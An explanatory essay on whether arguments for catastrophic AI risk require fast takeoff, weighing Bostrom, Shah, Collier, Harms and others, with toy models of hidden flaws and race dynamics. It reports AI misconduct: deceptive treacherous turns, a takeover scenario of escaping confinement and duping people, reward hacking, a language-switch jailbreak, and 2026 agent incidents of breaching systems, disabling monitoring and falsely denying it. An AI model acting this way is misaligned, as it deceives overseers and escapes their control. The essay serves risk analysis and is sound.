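# Does the case for catastrophic AI risk depend on fast takeoff or superintelligence?

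## What does the classical argument assume, and what is each assumption for?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The best-known case for taking this risk seriously is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Even a sceptical retrospective, Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), credits the book with doing more than any other on its topic to move AI safety worries from "silly" to "serious". Bostrom drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had been writing about self-improving machines since the late 1990s.

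In the story that made the argument famous, one AI rapidly improves itself, becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and takes over the world to pursue goals nobody intended it to have. Other writers have since made arguments that each leave out some part of this story. We need to know what each part was for to judge whether these arguments reach the same conclusion.

### The argument in brief

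1. An AI of roughly human ability begins to improve itself and soon becomes a superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field.
2. It gets there so far ahead of any rival that it holds a decisive strategic advantage: enough superiority for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition.
3. It is misaligned, which is to say that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject.
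4. Almost any such aims give it reason to gather resources, keep itself running and remove threats.
5. Humans are a possible threat and a certain source of materials, and they cannot stop it. They die out, or lose control of their future for good.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea of self-improvement to I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further ways to improve. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why human history might be a poor guide to the speed of such a loop. People use what they learn to learn more, but nobody has yet rewritten the human brain, whereas a program could rewrite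 the part of itself that makes discoveries.

Bostrom expresses the speed of the process as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first, human programmers supply most of the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If the effort is proportional to intelligence *I*, say *cI*, and recalcitrance stays at a constant *R*, then d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*R*)*I*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion.

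Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the loop should either peter out or "go FOOM", and he thought a well-balanced middle course unlikely (quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*). The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and the two debated the question online late that year. By 2018, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over the gradualist side. The evidence on speed remains in dispute.

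The steps about goals rest on two theses. The orthogonality thesis says that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Such a goal is far easier to program than human flourishing, so a developer in a hurry might well choose something like it. The instrumental convergence thesis says that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek power, resources and self-preservation. The pi-calculating AI, for example, could calculate more digits if it had more hardware and avoided being switched off. Bostrom concludes only that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence, and he admits that the reasoning has loose ends.

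### The work each assumption does

| Assumption | What it contributes | What is open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Leaves no time to learn from error; lets one project outrun the rest | People might find and fix misalignment; rivals might keep up |
| A single dominant AI | Removes outside resistance | Other AIs, or states that use them, might hold it in check |
| Expected-utility maximization | Makes the pursuit of power relentless | An AI might settle for enough, or shun some acts altogether |
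| Superhuman capability | Guarantees that humans lose | Humans might win, or recover later |

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom considers it complete only when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. On his scale, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A looser and more practical usage calls a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months, too short for institutions to respond, and gradual if it takes years and AI transforms the economy before it far exceeds human ability. Under this usage, Bostrom's moderate takeoffs could be either fast or gradual.

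Bostrom writes that in a slow takeoff people can try one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties, while in a fast one it may be too late to act before anyone notices anything unusual. A fast takeoff would also leave little time for warning shots, the visible but survivable AI failures that could prompt people to correct course. Bostrom also expected a misaligned AI to behave well while it was weak and to strike once resistance was useless, a pattern he named the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in testing proves very little, and humanity gets only one chance, though others dispute that. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the worry about time beyond misaligned AI to a range of problems, such as the rights of digital beings, that would arrive faster than human institutions can deliberate.

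Speed also matters to the race between developers, because a head start counts for more when the race is short. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the follower lagged by about one to sixty months. A takeoff of a few days is shorter than any of those lags. A lead can also be decisive in a longer takeoff if progress speeds up towards the end. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and one project reaches human level six months before the next. The leader reaches superintelligence in month twelve. The follower doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen, which gives the leader three months to shut the follower's project down.

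A world is unipolar if one AI or developer dominates it, and multipolar if several have comparable power. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democracy, a tyranny or a machine. The unipolar assumption matters because an agent's power over the future depends on what others can do to stop it. It also supports instrumental convergence. Bostrom concedes that when an AI cannot rule out powerful rivals, its reasons for acquiring resources become entangled with "strategic considerations that we do not currently fully understand".

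An actor able to take over the world might still decline to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to conquer everyone else. Bostrom lists several restraints on human organizations: they value extra resources less the more they already have, they accept outcomes that are good enough, they rule out certain acts whatever the consequences, their members fear betrayal by one another, and conquest brings losses. An AI need not share these restraints. The contrast is sharpest for an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value, measured on one consistent scale. Bostrom notes that a person will typically not stake all their capital on a fifty–fifty chance of doubling it. An agent that values every unit of resources as much as the last is indifferent to that bet, since 0.5 × 2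 = 1, and accepts it if the chance of winning rises to 51 per cent. The same reasoning would favour a risky bid for control of the world. But this depends partly on how the agent values resources, and a maximizer for which further gains soon cease to matter would turn the bet down.

The classical argument assumes superhuman capability to establish that the AI would win a conflict with humans. Bostrom suggests thinking of a superintelligence as smarter than a person in roughly the way a person is smarter than a beetle or a worm. In his takeover scenario, the AI hides its growing ability, talks or hacks its way out of confinement, collects money and helpers, and strikes when it no longer needs secrecy. In his scenario it can then make its victory last by sending out self-copying space probes, with error-correcting code that keeps its goals from drifting. This is an extreme case of lock-in,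 in which a state of affairs becomes so stable that it persists for an extremely long time. Human-level AI, which is about as able as the best human experts at most cognitive work though possibly faster and more numerous, is not guaranteed such a victory. But a takeover may not require superhuman skill at every step. In one version, which Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky, an AI emails DNA designs to commercial laboratories and dupes somebody into mixing the products. Inventing the molecules takes superhuman research, but Bostrom notes that the remaining steps require only human intelligence.

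### Slower takeoffs, several AIs, and what Adamczewski found

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but wrote that nobody could exclude a slow one, and that several projects would then very probably go through it side by side. He devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes, in which cheap digital workers push human wages below subsistence. He compared human workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. But humans own capital, so if property rights held, they could grow richer in absolute terms even while the machines' share of the economy approached 100 per cent. Bostrom thought this kind of world might not be attractive and might not last, since a singleton could still form later. His central argument for catastrophe, however, starts from the first mover's advantage.

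Some ways of laying out the argument show the role of speed more clearly than others. Betz (2017) reconstructs it premise by premise in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. There, the feedback loop supports only the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. Catastrophe then follows from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the premise that an early superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth. That last premise assumes a great deal about what everyone else does in the meantime.

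In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) argues that three steps in Bostrom's book implicitly assume a discontinuous jump in AI capabilities: the decisive strategic advantage, the impossibility of solving alignment by trial and error, and the treacherous turn. Without a jump, the leading system is only somewhat better than the next one. Its weaker predecessors will have shown their faults while people could still switch them off, and some will have tried to deceive their developers and failed. On this reading, the book's conclusion that catastrophe is likely depends on the jump.

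Adamczewski also described how later authors dropped some of these assumptions. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace drop the assumption of a jump but keep misalignment. In their version, somewhat misaligned AIs spread through the economy and human values gradually lose influence over the future. This requires AIs collectively to be far ahead of people, but no single AI has to be far ahead of the others. The result is disempowerment, humanity's loss of effective influence over its own future, whether or not people die. Adamczewski found Christiano and Grace noncommittal on whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Other authors drop misalignment as well and worry about misuse, war between great powers or the erosion of values under competition. He judged that these harms would rarely be existential in scale.

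Christiano had expressed doubts earlier, in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He agreed that very fast change could give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. He pointed out that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project with a modest fraction of world output. AI Impacts likewise says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. Bostrom's year-long race is a counterexample of sorts, since the leader wins through steep acceleration without a discontinuity.

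### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

Continuous progress has no large jumps between successive systems, but it can be very quick. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step from a slope that only looks like one from a distance. A reader's comment on the essay gives the extreme case of an AI that climbs from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence during 24 hours of training. This progress is continuous because the AI passes through every level in between, but few institutions could do anything useful in that time. The essay's author replied that developers with good automatic oversight could still halt the training partway. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the atomic bomb as its example of a real jump. If one essential component had been missing, the Manhattan Project would have had mostly useless metal rather than a weaker bomb to practise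 on.

Speed alone can produce many of the effects that Adamczewski attributes to discontinuity. A project outruns its rivals if its takeoff is short compared with their lag, and people run out of time to learn if the whole takeoff lasts a day. The treacherous turn depends more on a jump in abilities. If abilities grow continuously, some systems should at some point be inclined to deceive but bad at it, and developers could catch one, although in a 24-hour takeoff such a system might exist for only an hour.

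### What a missing premise costs

Removing a premise can weaken the argument in different ways. Sometimes the conclusion no longer follows. For example, without a decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't follow that the first superintelligence's goals determine the future, so the argument needs another premise. Sometimes the conclusion still follows but is less probable. Bostrom thought that if the takeoff lasted months or years, several projects might or might not go through it together. Sometimes the conclusion becomes less severe. Humans who own a shrinking share of a booming machine economy have lost influence, but they are alive and possibly rich.

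Leaving a premise out is also different from denying it. An argument that does not assume a fast takeoff applies whether or not one happens, while one that assumes takeoff will not be fast applies only if that is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a fast takeoff is 20 per cent, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent if takeoff is fast and 10 per cent if it is not. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. Somebody who accepts these numbers but prefers not to rest the case on speed should still put the risk at 18 per cent, because the 10 per cent figure is right only for somebody certain that takeoff will not be fast.

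The philosopher William MacAskill has remarked that many of the most prominent people in the field no longer push Bostrom's arguments. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a loss of confidence in a sudden jump in progress rather than a rejection of the arguments altogether. According to the paper, Christiano still accepts that an already superhuman AI would improve itself explosively if dropped into a world without any others. He expects progress to be very quick by the time AI reaches human level, and disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how much the world will have changed before then.

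## Does gradual progress give people the chance to correct misaligned AI?

If AI improves in small steps, people will work with many weaker systems before they meet one that could overpower them. Optimists expect the weaker systems to expose the faults in developers' methods while mistakes are still survivable. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made this argument in August 2019 in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He very roughly guessed a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people worried about the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual.

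Shah starts from the claim that AI systems will have less severe failures before they have one that kills everyone. On this view, people will notice the early failures, and researchers will find and remove the cause instead of covering up the symptom and putting the system back into use. By the time a system is strong enough to cause extinction, its developers should have removed the faults that would have led it to do so.

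Shah imagines gradual progress as an AI twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four times, with people learning at every stage. This progress need not be slow in calendar time. He would worry if developers had a twice-human system for a few months and somebody then deployed one 10,000 times as capable as a human. He thought humanity would probably be doomed if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week.

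Shah argued that an AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause extinction, because they would switch off one that openly worked against them. He would be very surprised if no weaker system had already tried this and been caught, so he was confident that people would notice misalignment. His interviewers suggested that people might see a deceptive system fail and blame the failure on unfamiliar inputs. He replied that somebody would want to know why a system had hidden information, but admitted that he had no particular argument to rule the possibility out. He also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would learn concepts that people use, such as agency and deception. A researcher might then find a part of the network that responds whenever one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive another.

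Shah supported his claim about repairs with the example of fairness research, a great deal of which followed once somebody noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Developers kept the systems in use meanwhile, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The precedent supports the idea that researchers work on problems they can see, but it is weaker evidence that they finish before the next system comes out, which has to be true for the argument to work in the case of deception.

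Shah expects people to notice misalignment in weaker systems, but Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn" contradicts this. In a treacherous turn, a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed. If Bostrom is right, the weaker systems will look safe, and a longer series of them will only make people more confident that AI is safe.

### Checkpoints

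Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a related argument from the popular press, which they call "checkpoints for intervention". According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the entire economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. On this view, people could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version, that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors also argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and so would have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason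 to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into facilities it had not been given access to, and keep copies of itself in many places. The team finds the decision whether to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. Recognising the danger may be hard because new abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning, and tools for interpreting a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading accounts. Agreement may be hard too, since no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

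This criticism fits a fast takeoff better than a gradual one. In a gradual takeoff, people would automate much of the economy and connect AI to important infrastructure while the systems were still weak enough to correct. Several of the checkpoints would then come before superintelligence, but this also makes them easier to pass without much thought. People would extend access because existing systems had behaved well, and the danger would come from later systems that inherited that access. The argument shows at most that people could intervene, and gives no reason to think they would know when to do so.

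### The dispute over "one shot"

In 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. They argue that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. This is a large part of why they expect failure.

In *More Was Possible*, a review that *Asterisk* magazine published that September, Collier objected that this conclusion needs a premise Yudkowsky and Soares barely mention. She accepted that it is almost impossible to solve a hard technical problem without learning from mistakes. But she argued that people can learn from the many mistakes weaker AIs will make, unless today's systems are so different from a superintelligence that studying them is useless. She thought only a radical discontinuity could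 make them so different. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she concluded, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent a good while there. Collier also pointed to a fault that developers had largely corrected. Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, became notorious for trying to break up a journalist's marriage, but by 2025 open hostility of that kind was extremely rare.

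Max Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the case does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their takeover story about an AI that cannot improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity. Most of their premises also have nothing to do with speed: that superintelligence is possible, that nobody knows how to give it the right values, that training an AI to be nice will not work, and that nearly any AI will want power.

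Harms used an analogy to defend the premise about having one chance, which might seem to be the exception. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but a miss kills everyone. In the same way, the first misaligned AI able to take over the world is a single test, whether it arrives after a week of progress or after ten years. A weaker AI that tries and fails may teach people something useful, but they still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. According to Harms, Yudkowsky considers current alignment research insufficient, not irrelevant as Collier claimed.

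Harms also conceded that slow progress is helpful and that what people learn from weaker systems may well make them better at alignment. The question is whether alignment work done on those systems will still apply to more capable ones.

In a comment below the essay, Clara Collier admitted that she should have chosen her words more carefully. She had gone back and forth between terms such as "fast takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" and settled on the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still held that the book's argument depends on a radical discontinuity between the first artificial general intelligence and the systems before it. Without one, she thought, Yudkowsky and Soares could argue only that alignment might fail, not that it must. She would have agreed with a book that said only that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

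Collier also questioned what it means for an AI to be "able to take over". She argued that no particular level of intelligence makes world domination possible, because it depends on what everyone else does. Some steps in a takeover may not depend mainly on intelligence. The biologists she had consulted doubted that an AI could engineer organisms as takeover scenarios require without many slow physical experiments. She therefore expected a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone.

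Harms agreed in turn that the book does not prove that everyone will die. It may be easy to predict that a godlike, misaligned superintelligence would crush humanity, but it is hard to predict how good alignment research will be when somebody first builds one. By this point neither of them was arguing that the outcome was certain, and they disagreed about how much people could learn before a superintelligence is built.

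Much of the discussion that followed was about Sable, the AI in the book's story. Its developer has it think overnight for sixteen hours, using a new method of running in parallel, and it works out how to get around the training meant to keep it from escaping. Collier argued that if Sable is only a stronger version of existing models, lessons from those models should help to contain it, and that if they don't, the story contains a discontinuity after all. She was not persuaded by the book's contrast between an AI's "deep" capabilities and the "shallow" tricks people use to restrain it, because she thought it relied on the choice of adjectives to settle the question.

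One commenter answered with an example from the book. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the refusals more easily by asking in Portuguese. An alarm that detects dangerous thoughts in a human language might similarly miss them once an AI reasons in concepts of its own. Another commenter pointed out that an update could disable the alarm in this way without making the AI any more capable. This is a good reply to Collier's dilemma because safeguards can then fail suddenly even when abilities grow smoothly. It does not show that they will, or that nobody would notice in time.

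A third commenter denied that there would be a single test. The commenter expected AIs to gradually take over more of the world's work and decisions, with developers correcting each version based on the last, so that no single release would decide the outcome. The commenter compared this to genetic engineering, which might gradually produce people superior to everyone alive today without anyone ever building "the superhuman" at a particular moment. Others replied that the point of no return could come long before anyone saw a takeover, and that the hopeful view holds only if people can contain every failure along the way.

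In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris identified a different gap in the book. He was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with techniques like today's. But he argued that this doesn't mean everyone will die whenever somebody builds one, because the world may be very different by then. Powerful AI may have existed for years. Researchers may be far more experienced, and will have seen their systems take unintended actions with noticeably bad consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that none of this changes the outcome, and Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book to support that assumption.

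Years of human-level AI would matter especially if those AIs could do alignment research themselves. One commenter on the review compared this plan to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, and called it "only moderately crazy". Shlegeris did not think survival was assured either, because many of the reasons for hope depend on every company with a dangerous model applying safety measures competently.

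Harms is right that if an AI is ever able to take over, there will be a first time, and that slower progress does not give people a second attempt at preventing a takeover. But the chance of succeeding on the first attempt is a separate question. The first crewed flight of a spacecraft is also a single test for the people on board. Engineers prepare for it with uncrewed flights that resemble it as closely as possible, and they need to know how many of the possible faults those flights can reveal.

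### How many flaws stay hidden

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that there is a flaw in the way developers align their systems. With probability *h* the flaw is hidden, which means that nothing reveals it until an AI is strong enough to win. Otherwise it is visible, and each of the *k* generations of AI before that point has a chance *d* of revealing it. Suppose also that developers fix every flaw they see. The flaw then survives if it is hidden, or if it is visible but all *k* generations fail to reveal it:

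chance that the flaw survives = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)^*k*

The following figures are invented for illustration, with *d* set at 0.3:

| Chance that a flaw is hidden | 2 earlier generations | 10 earlier generations | Unlimited generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.1 | 54% | 13% | 10% |
| *h* = 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 50% |

Gradual progress helps a lot if few flaws are hidden. Going from two generations to ten then cuts the chance that a flaw survives by about 42 percentage points. If half of flaws are hidden, the same change cuts it by only 23 points, and adding more generations can never bring it below 50 per cent. Slower progress may also raise *d*, the chance of detecting a visible flaw, since people can study each generation for longer. But neither more generations nor better detection of visible flaws changes *h*, the share of flaws that are hidden.

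Shah and Harms differ mainly about *h*. Shah would be astonished if deception had never appeared in a weaker system, which implies that *h* is small. Harms suggests that an AI which cannot take over may not think about doing so, because such thoughts would be useless to it. The first AI to put serious effort into scheming could then be the first dangerous one. Harms is unsure whether this will happen and says the case does not rest on it. In the model, however, lowering *h* from 0.5 to 0.1 with ten earlier generations reduces the chance that the flaw survives from 51 to 13 per cent.

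The value of *h* depends partly on how capable an AI must be before it would start to plot against people, and how capable it must be for its plot to succeed. People may have several generations of AI in which to catch plotting if it starts while AIs are still clumsy, but none if AIs start only when they can win. An AI that could plot earlier but chose to wait would be just as hard to catch by watching its behaviour. Researchers could still lower *h* if they learned to read an AI's aims from its internal workings instead of waiting for it to misbehave.

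The model's assumptions favour the optimists in some respects. It follows a single flaw, and there may be many. If there are five independent flaws, any one of which would be fatal, and each has a 13 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 49 per cent. The model also assumes that every repair works. If a fifth of repairs only suppress the symptom, turning a visible flaw into a hidden one, the chance that a given flaw survives rises from 13 to 30 per cent, with *h* at 0.1 and ten generations. Separately, developers might see a flaw and not fix it because they are afraid of falling behind.

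On the other hand, some flaws that go uncorrected might not lead to catastrophe. One safeguard might work where another fails, and a slightly misaligned AI might not aim to take over.

### The agent failures of 2026

Shah's first claim has held up well so far. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers, failed repeatedly in ways that people survived. OpenAI disclosed in July that, during an internal evaluation, its agents had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's technical account in August, attributed the breach to a powerful agent with plenty of time and money and an impossible task. OpenAI said the behaviour was unintended and that the agents were running without the kind of safeguards it uses in its public products.

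In September OpenAI published six more cases under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in one of them an agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by the middle of October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

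Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such problems. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from system cards, Anthropic's reports on its new models. Its compilers believe most of the 24 happened in real use, and they left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour.

People noticed these failures, but often late. The cases OpenAI published in October included two new ones that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner to the Hugging Face breach. By 26 September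 it had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

Delays like these are tolerable when the damage is small and the next system is much like the last. They matter more as progress speeds up. If developers take four months to discover a failure and release a new generation every three months, they will have built the next system before they know what was wrong with the last one, so ten generations will give them fewer than ten useful chances to correct course.

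OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. This is close to what Shah predicted, because people caught an AI that was too weak to take over making a false statement about its own conduct. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence with a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Without one, it is hard to know whether a repair has fixed the cause.

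These nineteen published cases are good evidence that some dangerous-looking behaviour appears early. They don't show what share of flaws remains hidden, because a company can publish only the flaws it has found. The agents in these cases also had no realistic chance of taking over the world, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what a stronger system would do if it had one.

It is also unclear whether failures will become easier or harder to see. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its new model, Astra, revealed about possible misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers and outside experts had warned that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. If this continues, *d* will fall from one generation to the next, and some flaws that people could once have seen will become hidden.

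Other research points the opposite way. OpenAI has used reasoning models to search conversations for signs that a model had failed to help its user, including signs the user had missed. More capable models were better at finding them. This should raise *d* for failures that affect users. It helps less against an AI that deliberately serves its users well until it no longer needs to, because their reactions would not reveal its misalignment.

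### Do repairs reach the cause?

The evidence is mixed for Shah's remaining claim, that researchers will fix causes. One commenter on Harms's essay pointed to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. In some cases, reward hacking was severe in OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The companies knew about the problem before release but could not solve it in time. The commenter added that it had since become less severe and expected further improvement. Collier thought that companies could solve it if they made it a priority.

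The cause of a fault can also be hard to establish. Another commenter, who works at MIRI, discussed sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. A common explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, so training on those ratings teaches the model to flatter. If so, sycophancy should increase as training goes on. The commenter examined a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues and found that only two of three kinds of sycophancy had increased during this training. Sycophancy was also substantial before the training began, which we would not expect from the explanation alone. These findings do not refute the explanation, but they show that the cause of even a familiar and much-studied fault can remain unsettled.

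Anthropic has tested more directly whether a repair carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) worked with older Claude models that misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. They did better by training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, which reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

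This is encouraging for Shah because some training does change behaviour well beyond the examples used. But a company that looked only at the test score could have mistaken the narrow repair for a real one. Anthropic has not found a method that works reliably. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

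Even the better result concerns whether good behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another. The optimists also need it to carry over from AIs that cannot take over to AIs that can. Researchers can test an AI in a simulation where a takeover seems possible, but an AI that recognises the simulation may behave well there whatever its aims are.

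## Can competition prevent correction even when progress is gradual?

A developer that finds a flaw in its AI has to stop to fix it, and it loses ground if its rivals carry on. The classical conclusion could therefore follow even without a fast takeoff that leaves no time to correct errors. In a longer race, developers may have years to correct them but use those years to get ahead instead.

Suppose two companies are equally advanced and each releases a new generation of AI every four months. One finds a flaw. Tracing and removing the cause would take three months, while a patch that hides the symptom would take a week. If the company removes the cause, it falls most of a generation behind. If both companies patch, they stay level and build stronger systems that still have the flaw.

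In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories accepted that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

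### How a race uses up the time

A company in a hurry may test less and miss flaws it could have found. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails, sent months before the Hugging Face breach, in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

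Competition also favours cheap fixes. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that in a slow takeoff companies will do much alignment work by default, because the problems will already have shown up in their products. The worry is that they won't be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. A company earns money by stopping its chatbot from insulting customers, but it earns nothing extra by changing what an AI would do if it could take over, so a rival can skip that work without losing sales.

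Dependence on deployed systems grows with time, so in this respect a gradual takeoff is worse than a fast one. Once hospitals, banks and ministries run on an AI, withdrawing it itself does damage. Investors also come to depend on AI. Axios attributed about 40 per cent of the stock market's value to expectations about AI, and reported that a record third of American wealth was in stocks. Governments will hesitate to halt an industry of that size over a flaw that has not yet hurt many people.

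Distrust between states is harder to deal with than rivalry between companies, because nobody can bind two great powers the way a government can bind all the companies on its territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment, draw resources away from safety research and encourage secrecy. The race would also hinder cooperation on safety research that both countries need.

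### When developers see a flaw and don't fix it

The simple model of flaw survival, in which a flaw is hidden with probability *h* and each of *k* generations has a chance *d* of revealing a visible one, assumed that developers fix whatever they see. Let *f* be the chance that they really fix a flaw once they have seen it. If they make only one attempt, then:

chance that the flaw survives = 1 − *f*(1 − *h*)[1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*]

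To get rid of the flaw, three things have to go right: it is visible, some generation reveals it, and the repair works. The formula multiplies their probabilities and subtracts the result from 1. With *h* = 0.1, *d* = 0.3 and ten generations, again invented numbers, it gives:

| Chance that a seen flaw is really fixed | Chance that the flaw survives |
|---|---|
| *f* = 1 | 13% |
| *f* = 0.8 | 30% |
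| *f* = 0.5 | 56% |
| *f* = 0.25 | 78% |

Halving the reliability of repairs does about as much harm as cutting the generations from ten to two, since 56 per cent is close to the 54 per cent for two generations with perfect fixing. Extra generations can't make up for the less reliable repairs, because with *f* at 0.5 the figure never falls below 55 per cent. If the race also cuts testing, so that *d* drops to 0.1, the figure rises to 71 per cent.

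The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers get only one attempt to fix each flaw. This assumption fits cases where a bad patch hides the symptom permanently. If a badly repaired flaw shows up again and developers make a fresh attempt each time, only 28 per cent of flaws survive when *f* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *f* for real AI systems, so these numbers only illustrate how the factors interact.

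A race also involves several developers, and a careless one can harm people even if the others are careful. If three companies each have a 13 per cent chance of failing to fix a fatal flaw, and their flaws are independent, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one company will fail. Companies that use similar methods will tend to share flaws, which lowers this figure.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

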